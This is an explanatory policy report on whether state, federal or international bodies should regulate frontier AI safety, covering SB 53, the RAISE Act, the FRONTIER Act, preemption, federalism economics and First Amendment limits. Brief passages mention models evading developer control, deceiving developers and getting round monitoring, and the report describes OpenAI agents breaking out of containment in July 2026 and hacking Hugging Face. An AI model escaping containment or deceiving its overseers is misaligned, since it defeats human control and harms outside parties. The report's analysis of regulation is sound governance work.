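# Who should set safety rules for frontier AI: state agencies, federal bodies or international bodies

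## What frontier AI safety rules are and who sets them now

Frontier AI safety rules are requirements on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are meant to lower the chance that such a model contributes to mass death or billions of dollars in damage. Some are statutes with fines, while others are promises that companies have made to a government and could withdraw. In the United States, three states have passed statutes, Congress has a bill before it, and the White House relies on voluntary agreements. The European Union has its own binding rules. Governments and companies disagree about whether state, federal or international bodies should set the rules, partly because they treat several different jobs as one.

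### Which models, and which companies

American legislators define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers it learns from data, and each adjustment takes computation. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A system that only reads X-rays would therefore fall outside the definition, however much computation its training used. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The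 New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold in almost the same words.

Training computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet know what the finished model will be able to do. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favour tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A training method that needs less computation could still produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

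For now the threshold covers few companies, because training at this scale is expensive. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, described its targets as models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train. Legislators also wanted the rules to cover few companies. The SB 53 findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praising the pending federal bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the leading edge.

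A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The state statutes define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, and large ones must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is their plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

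Revenue is a debatable measure of size in an industry where companies spend heavily before they earn. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses both revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer enters the large tier with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in a specified kind of spending; for the very large tier, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would face heavier duties under the federal bill but not under the state statutes.

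### What "catastrophic risk" means in law

In ordinary speech a catastrophe is a matter of degree, but the statutes give it numbers. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

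- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded lawful activity of the federal government, a fall in the value of a company's shares, and cases where a model repeats information that is already public in a similar form.

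Because the definition requires a "single incident," ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would fall outside it, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. Most of what the public complains about in AI would also fall outside it, including biased hiring software, lost jobs, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. Those are matters for other laws, so an adviser who hears that a state "regulates AI" should ask which kind of harm is meant. The definition is also less settled than the near-identical statutes suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, left out the single-incident condition. The FRONTIER Act restored it. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths instead of 50, according to the California Assembly Privacy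 and Consumer Protection Committee.

### The seven jobs inside "setting safety rules"

A proposal to "let Washington regulate" or "leave it to the states" bundles together seven jobs, which different bodies could do.

1. Defining whom the rules cover. Somebody has to draw lines such as 10^26 operations or $500 million, and redraw them as training methods change. In California the legislature keeps this power, and the Department of Technology only recommends changes.

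2. Setting minimum standards. This means deciding how much risk reduction is enough. SB 53 largely leaves that to the developer, who must describe its own thresholds and safeguards and then keep to them. The FRONTIER Act at least names a test. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), risk mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk.

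3. Testing models. Testers probe the model itself, to learn for instance whether it can help design a pathogen, break into a network or get round its monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, does this with companies that volunteer.

4. Auditing developers. An auditor examines the company: whether it followed its framework, and whether its public statements are accurate. Of the three states only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The June federal draft went further and would have had the government license the auditors, under the name of independent verification organizations (IVOs).

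5. Receiving incident reports. An office has to take in reports of critical safety incidents, judge them and warn others. In the state statutes such an incident is a theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control with the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, or a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The first three require that harm has already happened. The June federal draft did not require it, though it left deception out.

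6. Ordering a halt. This is the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model because it is too dangerous. SB 53 gives it to nobody. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that document covers ownership and contact details and has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.

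7. Imposing penalties or liability. A penalty is a sum the government collects from a developer that broke a rule, up to $1 million per violation in California. Liability means compensating the people who suffered the damage. New York's statute provides for penalties and creates no right for private persons to sue over violations, though it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

A single government can divide these jobs among agencies. New York sends incident reports to an office in its Department of Financial Services and leaves it to the attorney general to sue over unreported incidents. But some of the jobs depend on others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal blueprint from OpenAI, objects that severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits form a sequence, and that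 the methods they rest on do not yet exist. Without a minimum standard, an auditor can check only whether a company did what it promised, and a company that promised little will pass. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Industry has an obvious interest in delay, but Schruers and the critique of OpenAI's blueprint agree that audits need a defined standard first.

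### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Whatever jobs the federal government takes on, Congress must decide what happens to state rules on the same subject. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes in two main forms.

Under floor preemption, a federal minimum displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones standing. The federal minimum wage works this way. California sets a higher wage, which employers in Los Angeles must pay. Georgia sets a lower one, but most employers in Atlanta must still pay the federal wage. Under ceiling preemption, a federal rule stops states from demanding more than it does. If Congress barred states from requiring more than the federal minimum wage, the Los Angeles employers could pay the federal minimum.

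Both forms have been proposed for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on how AI developers disclose risks, submit to outside audits and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would make the bill a ceiling in those three areas. On 19 November one of its two lead sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor. Neither version is law. The main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

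States also override local rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but it overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The position in December 2026

| Level | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
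| Illinois | SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| US federal, voluntary | White House accord; CAISI testing | Operating, without legal force |
| US federal, proposed | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House |
| European Union | AI Act | Binding |
| Global | United Nations bodies, summits, talks between governments | Mainly advice and dialogue |

Only one of the three state statutes binds anyone yet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six companies signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its first deadlines fall at the end of December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act has gone no further than referral to committee. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the present Congress ends in early January, it will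 lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Three answers to the question of level

Some people want states to keep writing rules, including Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah. He told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, and that a three-year bar on state action would be "a lifetime in AI". His own bill, which would have applied to developers above 10^26 operations, died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But he also said on the panel that states should handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks that SB 53 and its two successors address.

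Supporters of federal rules argue that one national rule should govern companies whose products reach every state at once. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and Trahan's fellow lead sponsor, takes this position. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Supporters are now divided over the ceiling. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes when Lau and colleagues wrote at the start of December, and she may go ahead without him.

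Advocates of international rules point out that a model trained in one country can do damage in another. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay of May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote that they expected the most powerful AI projects to eventually need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They would have left some questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

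## Matching each regulatory job to where its costs and benefits fall

Much of the disagreement over whether state, federal or international bodies should set safety rules is about who benefits from a rule, who pays for it, and whether those people can vote in the jurisdiction that wrote it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly using schools, parks and pollution as examples. Their answer depends on how far a rule's effects spread, which differs among the seven regulatory jobs.

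### The economics of federalism

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for local government in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If one town wants five parks and its neighbour wants one, a national rule of three parks per town suits neither, whereas two town councils can each build what their residents want. Oates's decentralization theorem holds that local provision of a service is at least as efficient as uniform national provision, as long as the service affects only people inside the jurisdiction and the local government can supply it as cheaply as the central one.

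Both conditions can fail. A spillover is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the jurisdiction, such as smoke that drifts over a state line. Officials in the upwind state have little reason to count the harm downwind, because they answer to their own voters. Oates's ideal jurisdiction covers exactly the people a service affects. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) draws on this literature to propose, as a rule of thumb, that each AI issue go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. The paper adds that states tend to regulate better where a market is highly differentiated. The market for frontier models is not highly differentiated, since a developer sells much the same model everywhere.

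Defenders of state rules usually cite Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent from a 1932 Supreme Court decision striking down an Oklahoma law on licences for ice sellers. He wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". People who quote him tend to leave out the phrase about risk to the rest of the country. Oklahoma's ice licences affected people in Oklahoma, but a California order to shut down ChatGPT could also cut off users in other states.

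Competition between states may also weaken rules. In a race to the bottom, each state relaxes its standards to attract companies, until all have laxer rules than any would have chosen alone. Oates and Robert Schwab showed in a 1988 model that this need not happen if the same residents suffer the pollution and earn the wages, because each community then has reason to set the right standard. Their result holds only if the damage stays within the community, which it would not in a pandemic or a cyberattack. There is little sign of such a race in frontier AI so far. California hosts several of the largest developers and has passed more AI laws than any other state. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, reports that the Republican governors of Utah and Texas have been cracking down on the development of data centres, which states might be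 expected to court.

### How one market's rules spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a movement in the other direction, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, so carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell there. Other states adopted California's limits, and companies that had already paid to meet them had a reason to support them elsewhere.

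Anu Bradford, a law professor, found the same pattern in European rules and named it the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She lists five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a preference for strict ones, a target that cannot escape the rules by moving, and a product that companies cannot cheaply make in different versions for different places.

The last condition matters most for frontier AI. A developer can withhold a finished model from one market, or add a filter for users there, but training a second model for them would be extremely expensive. A training rule set by one large market therefore becomes a rule for everybody. Paperwork is easier to vary, because a company can send one kind of incident report to California and another to New York.

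Rules also spread when other legislators copy them, as some California politicians want. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom brought an 85-page plan for frontier AI to Washington in November and offered it as "a template" for federal regulation.

### A worked example

This example uses two hypothetical rules. It assumes that each government counts only the benefits and costs to its own people, and adopts a rule when the benefits exceed the costs. It also assumes that the United States receives a quarter of any worldwide effect, roughly its share of world output, and that California receives 12% of that quarter, roughly its share of the US population.

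Rule A requires developers to test their models and guard the weights against theft. It prevents $20 billion of expected damage a year worldwide, of which $5 billion would have fallen on Americans, including $0.6 billion on Californians. It costs $4 billion. Of that, $2 billion falls on California, where the developers have their staff and pay their taxes, $1.5 billion falls on other states, and $0.5 billion falls abroad.

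Rule B keeps every new model off the market for months while engineers check whether it could damage California's power grid. The check is worth $2 billion to Californians, $1.5 billion to other Americans with similar equipment, and $0.5 billion abroad. The delay costs users $20 billion worldwide, divided the same way as Rule A's benefits.

| Who decides | Rule A: benefit / cost ($bn) | Adopts A? | Rule B: benefit / cost ($bn) | Adopts B? |
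|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.6 / 2.0 | No | 2.0 / 0.6 | Yes |
| United States | 5.0 / 3.5 | Yes | 3.5 / 5.0 | No |
| World | 20 / 4 | Yes | 4 / 20 | No |

California regulates too little in the first case and too much in the second. A government with a share *b* of the total benefit *B* and a share *c* of the total cost *C* adopts a rule when *bB* > *cC*, or equivalently when *B/C* > *c/b*. California gets 3% of the benefits of Rule A and bears 50% of the costs, so it adopts the rule only if total benefits are nearly 17 times total costs.

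The national government has a milder version of the same problem. It will adopt Rule A only if the worldwide benefits are at least 3.5 times the worldwide costs. If the rule prevented only $12 billion of damage, Americans would gain $3 billion and pay $3.5 billion, so the government would reject it even though its worldwide benefits were three times its costs.

If California instead received 3% of the benefits and bore 3% of the costs, it would decide exactly as a world government would. The risk of a bad choice comes from a gap between the two shares, so a spillover alone does not show that a state will choose badly.

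Legislatures follow this calculation only loosely. California has the most to lose from a rule like A, yet it was the first state to pass a frontier safety law. One reason is that SB 53 costs developers less than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. Another is that politicians can win credit beyond their own state, and the Los Angeles Times calls Newsom a likely presidential contender for 2028. Illinois fits the model better. No leading developer has its headquarters there, and it was the first state to require annual audits.

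### The case for national rules

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) objected to SB 1047 while it was before the California legislature. They worried about a patchwork of state rules, but their most fundamental objection was about representation. Californians may weigh the risks of AI against its benefits differently from other Americans, and because most of the laboratories are in California, its legislature could decide for people who have no vote there. This objection holds even when a state's share of the costs equals its share of the benefits, because two legislatures with identical interests will still choose differently if one thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does.

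One proposal sorts AI regulation into three types. Model-level rules govern how developers build and release a model, use-level rules govern AI in a setting such as a classroom or an insurance company, and conduct-level rules apply general law, such as the law of fraud, regardless of the tool used. Under the proposal, Congress should preempt state model-level rules, while states experiment with use-level rules, for instance by taking different approaches to AI in job searches. The proposal concedes that the types overlap, so even a narrow preemption law would displace some rules on use and conduct.

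In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier proposes a similar division, in which the federal government regulates AI development and the states regulate its uses. His argument is partly constitutional and partly economic, and the economic part compares AI with pork. When California restricted pork sales based on how the pigs were raised, farmers could build new pens for the Californian market. But an AI developer cannot afford separate training runs for California and the rest of the country, so residents of other states would bear the delay and expense of California's preferences.

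That is a strong argument against state rules on training or release, but SB 53 contains neither and lets developers choose their own safeguards. The argument would apply much more strongly to the measures California may adopt next, because each would affect users everywhere. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts behind Newsom's plan recommend state safety standards, government limits on using AI to design AI, and power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

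Ball and Rozenshtein also point to electrical outlets, which do not differ from state to state. But wiring is uniform largely because states and cities adopt a private model code into their own law, which shows that shared technical standards can produce uniformity without federal preemption.

The representation argument also applies to people outside the United States, though its proponents do not take it that far. Frazier notes that a change to a training run can affect billions of people around the world, and those outside the United States have no more say in Congress than Ohioans have in California's legislature. His appeal to the Constitution settles who should govern Americans, but it does not make the United States a good fit for setting a rule with global effects.

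### The case for parallel state rules

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that AI is too large and changes too fast for one legislature. He says several independent bodies working in parallel will have different ideas and cover issues that a single regulator would miss. He adds that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began.

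Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, holds the same view for practical reasons. He told the December panel that he was not confident Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and he plans to reintroduce his transparency bill in the coming session. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, described at the same panel how state experiments could benefit the whole country. Keith reports that Butler wants Congress to identify the strongest protections states have established and match them in federal law.

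For that to work, states have to try different rules and measure the results. The three frontier statutes are close copies, apart from the Illinois audits, so they test few ideas. Measuring results is harder still, because catastrophes are rare and five years without one would be almost no evidence of whether SB 53 had helped. States can compare smaller things, such as how many incidents companies report, what auditors find and what compliance costs. The California effect, in which a developer applies the strictest state's rule everywhere, spreads a good rule quickly, but it weakens even these comparisons because it leaves no state as a control group.

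A state experiment can show legislators how much opposition a law provokes, but it may end before they learn whether the law works. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Other states held back. CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) records that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination introduced in 2025 failed. Colorado first postponed its own law to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with a milder one based on notices. The original law's main duties had not yet taken effect, so legislators could not learn whether they reduced discrimination. The replacement also followed lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast.

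Weinberg, like Fiefia, would not leave catastrophic risk to the states alone. He wants Congress to set minimum standards for existential safety, national security and cross-border harm. Both disagree with Frazier mainly about whether states may set stricter rules once a federal rule exists.

### The governors' proposal

On 22 November 2026 the bipartisan National Governors Association published principles that try to settle the matter. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, had begun assembling the group behind them that autumn, arguing that governors could not wait while the federal government failed to act. The association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) names three other leaders: Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah.

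*‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a plan with six principles. Under the first, the federal government would address national and international risks as companies develop AI, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. The other principles say that policy should advance innovation and protect the public together, and help workers who face disruption. Safeguards should match risks for which there is credible evidence. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict one another, or favour large companies over small ones. The plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for reports of serious incidents.

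Read strictly, this assigns the subject of SB 53 and its successors to the federal government, since those laws regulate developers. None of the four leading governors comes from a state with a frontier statute, so they would not be giving up a law of their own. But the governors do not ask Congress to displace the existing laws. They urged it to be careful about overriding states, and according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), they will judge any preemption against the association's standing principles of federalism. An adviser could cite the document to support a federal floor or, less convincingly, a narrow ceiling.

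The line between development and use is also not always clear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents had not been released and no customer was using them, so rules on use would not have covered the attack, even though it harmed an outside company. David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, avoids this problem by dividing regulation by subject. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the federal government the main role in national security, cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and leaves data centres and ordinary injury claims to the states. He considers SB 53 a good temporary measure that a similar federal law could replace.

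### What a patchwork costs

Opponents of state laws often cite a figure from CCIA, Schruers's trade group. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, built the estimate from two parts.

The smaller part is $39 billion in cheaper federal contracts. Wagener starts from $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years. He multiplies a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI by an assumed 20% rise in adoption under uniform rules, which gives a 3% saving.

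The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and the method used to estimate it is flawed. Wagener takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He applies the usual federal tax share of 17.3% to the extra output and credits all of the resulting revenue to preemption. His comparison case, in which state laws survive, includes none of the gain. The calculation therefore assumes that state laws would eliminate the whole economic benefit of AI, although he claims only that they would slow adoption significantly. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra tax revenue would be about $56 billion.

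Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. For that estimate, Wagener used a higher productivity gain from AI tools and a different growth forecast. Neither estimate measures what any company spent to comply with a state law, and both cover AI rules of every kind, only a few of which bind frontier developers.

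Counts of bills are similarly misleading. CCIA reports 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the government-relations firm MultiState, has nearly the same totals, 1,136 and 136, but also sorts the enacted laws by what they require. By its count, 110 of the 136 put no duty on private developers or deployers. Many punish people who make deepfakes, and others set up study groups or govern the state's own use of AI. Only ten laws on its lists place duties on developers, and one of those, SB 53, is a frontier safety law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted more narrowly, tracking 210 bills that could affect private companies, about 20 of which passed.

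States are still passing AI laws, with 109 in 29 states by 1 July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork*. Schruers points to real conflicts, such as online safety laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data companies need to perform them. He also argues that small businesses suffer most. Both points count against state AI law in general, but much less against frontier statutes, which exempt small companies from their heavier duties.

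Weinberg calls the compliance costs a "rounding error" for frontier companies. Whether he is right depends on how many states legislate and how much their laws differ. Suppose each additional state rulebook requires 20 more employees at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. Three states would cost $30 million a year. Fifty would cost $500 million, which is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion but equals the entire revenue of a developer at the threshold for the large tier. Legislators could get a better estimate by asking developers how much it costs to comply with a second state's law once they already comply with the first.

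### A provisional match

On costs and benefits alone, the seven jobs belong at different levels.

| Job | How far its effects travel | Provisional level |
|---|---|---|
| Defining who is covered | Extra definitions add cost everywhere and little safety | National |
| Setting minimum standards | Worldwide, if they change training or release | National floor, then international agreement |
| Testing models | One result is useful to every government | National, with results shared abroad |
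| Auditing developers | One audit can serve many states | National standard; states may experiment until it exists |
| Receiving incident reports | Warnings help everywhere; emergency response is local | National office, with copies to states and other countries |
| Ordering a halt | Worldwide | National, with international coordination |
| Penalties and liability | Penalties follow the rule; injuries follow the victim | Penalties where the rule was made; liability in the states |

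The case for a single national halt power is weaker than it appears from the table. Suppose a regulator misses 20% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary cases. If a second regulator with the same record judges independently and either can order a halt, they miss only 4% of emergencies, but false alarms rise to almost 10%. The second regulator is worth having if a missed catastrophe does far more harm than a few days without a model. That favours letting a state such as California order a short emergency halt, with a quick federal decision on whether to extend it.

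Liability is the other contested entry. Ball and Rozenshtein would restrict state liability for what users do with a model, because the threat of lawsuits in one state can change the model for everyone. Beier would preserve ordinary state claims for negligence and fraud, which compensate victims without imposing technical standards. The theory of spillovers partly supports him, because if Texans can recover damages in Texas, a Californian developer has to pay for harm that neither it nor California would otherwise have to take into account.

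## What each level may lawfully do

The level best suited to a job on economic grounds may lack the legal power to do it. In the United States, a state may legislate on almost any subject unless the Constitution or a valid federal law stops it. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but its power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI models nationwide. The president and federal agencies usually need a statute from Congress before they can bind a company. An international body needs the consent of governments.

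### State rules and interstate commerce

States protect health, safety and welfare under a general authority called the police power. This authority supports building codes and vaccination requirements, and it also supports a safety statute for frontier AI developers. California therefore needed no federal permission to pass SB 53. Anyone who challenges such a law must show that it violates some other limit on state power.

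One limit on state laws comes from the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly bars a state from favouring its own businesses over out-of-state competitors. Opponents of state AI laws make two broader arguments: that a state may not control conduct outside its borders, and that courts should strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

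The Supreme Court considered both arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers lost, and all nine justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects in other states.

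California came closer to losing under the balancing test than the result suggests. Six justices thought courts could still balance burdens against benefits, and five thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, but only four held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found the claim of a substantial burden plausible but did not think a judge could weigh that burden against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought courts could balance but did not find the claim plausible. A case with a better-documented burden and a benefit that is easier to measure could produce a different majority.

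SB 53 should survive under *Ross* because it treats a developer in Seattle exactly like one in San Francisco, and publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. A state standard for training would be more vulnerable to challenge. Since a developer cannot cheaply train a separate model for California, the court would have to weigh the harm that delays would cause users in the other 49 states.

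An emergency halt raises the question of territory more directly, because *Ross* did not overrule older decisions against state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. California could probably stop a company from offering a dangerous model to Californians, but it would have more trouble stopping a Texas data centre from serving customers in Ohio, unless the developer's presence in California supplied the connection. A drafter can reduce the legal risk by limiting the halt power to models that a company develops or offers in the state.

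### State rules and compelled disclosure

When a government orders a company to publish something, it regulates the company's speech, and the First Amendment applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might use:

- Strict scrutiny requires the state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
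- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test also applies to commercial speech, but only to disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

Courts once applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. They became stricter after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices at crisis pregnancy centres and said that abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children, holding that it made businesses give opinions on what was harmful. Courts have also struck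 down cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones, even though people disputed that risk too.

In the main AI case so far, *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, and warned that there was a distinct possibility xAI would eventually win. The company appealed. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief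 supporting public access to this kind of information, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

Some of the disclosures in SB 53 face more legal risk under these tests than others. Basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, resemble a product label. A safety framework describes the company's own policies, and a Ninth Circuit panel suggested in a social media case that a state may require a company to publish policies it already has. Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable because they require a developer to judge how dangerous its product is, a question that divides experts. California can reply that each developer chooses its own thresholds and reaches its own conclusion. Confidential incident reports to a state office should be easier to defend than any required public disclosure.

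Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. That advice applies to Congress too, because a federal copy of SB 53 would face the same First Amendment tests.

In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI also argues that forcing it to disclose trade secrets takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). SB 53 reduces the risk of a similar claim by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

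### State rules and foreign affairs

The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign governments. Courts have also struck down state laws that interfered with federal diplomacy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the president control over sanctions. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to a state law on frontier AI because it concerned disclosure. California had ordered insurers to publish information about policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court ruled five to four that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling Holocaust-era insurance claims through agreements with European governments.

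SB 53 applies to developers regardless of nationality and sets no policy towards any country. A state law that imposed special duties on Chinese models would be much harder to defend, as would a binding promise by California to give its incident reports to a foreign regulator. An informal arrangement to exchange technical advice would probably be lawful. If a president signed an agreement with another government on how to disclose AI incidents, a developer could cite *Garamendi* to argue that the agreement preempted a conflicting state duty.

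### How Congress displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. It can do so in three ways.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives examples that leave states different amounts of power. A 1978 law barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". When Congress took over the regulation of vehicle emissions in 1967, it let California seek a waiver to keep its own rules. For nutrition labels, Congress set one national standard but let states enforce it.

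Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause, either when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose federal law required a developer to keep details of a stolen model secret for 30 days, while New York required it to publish them within three. The developer could not comply with both, and the federal duty would prevail.

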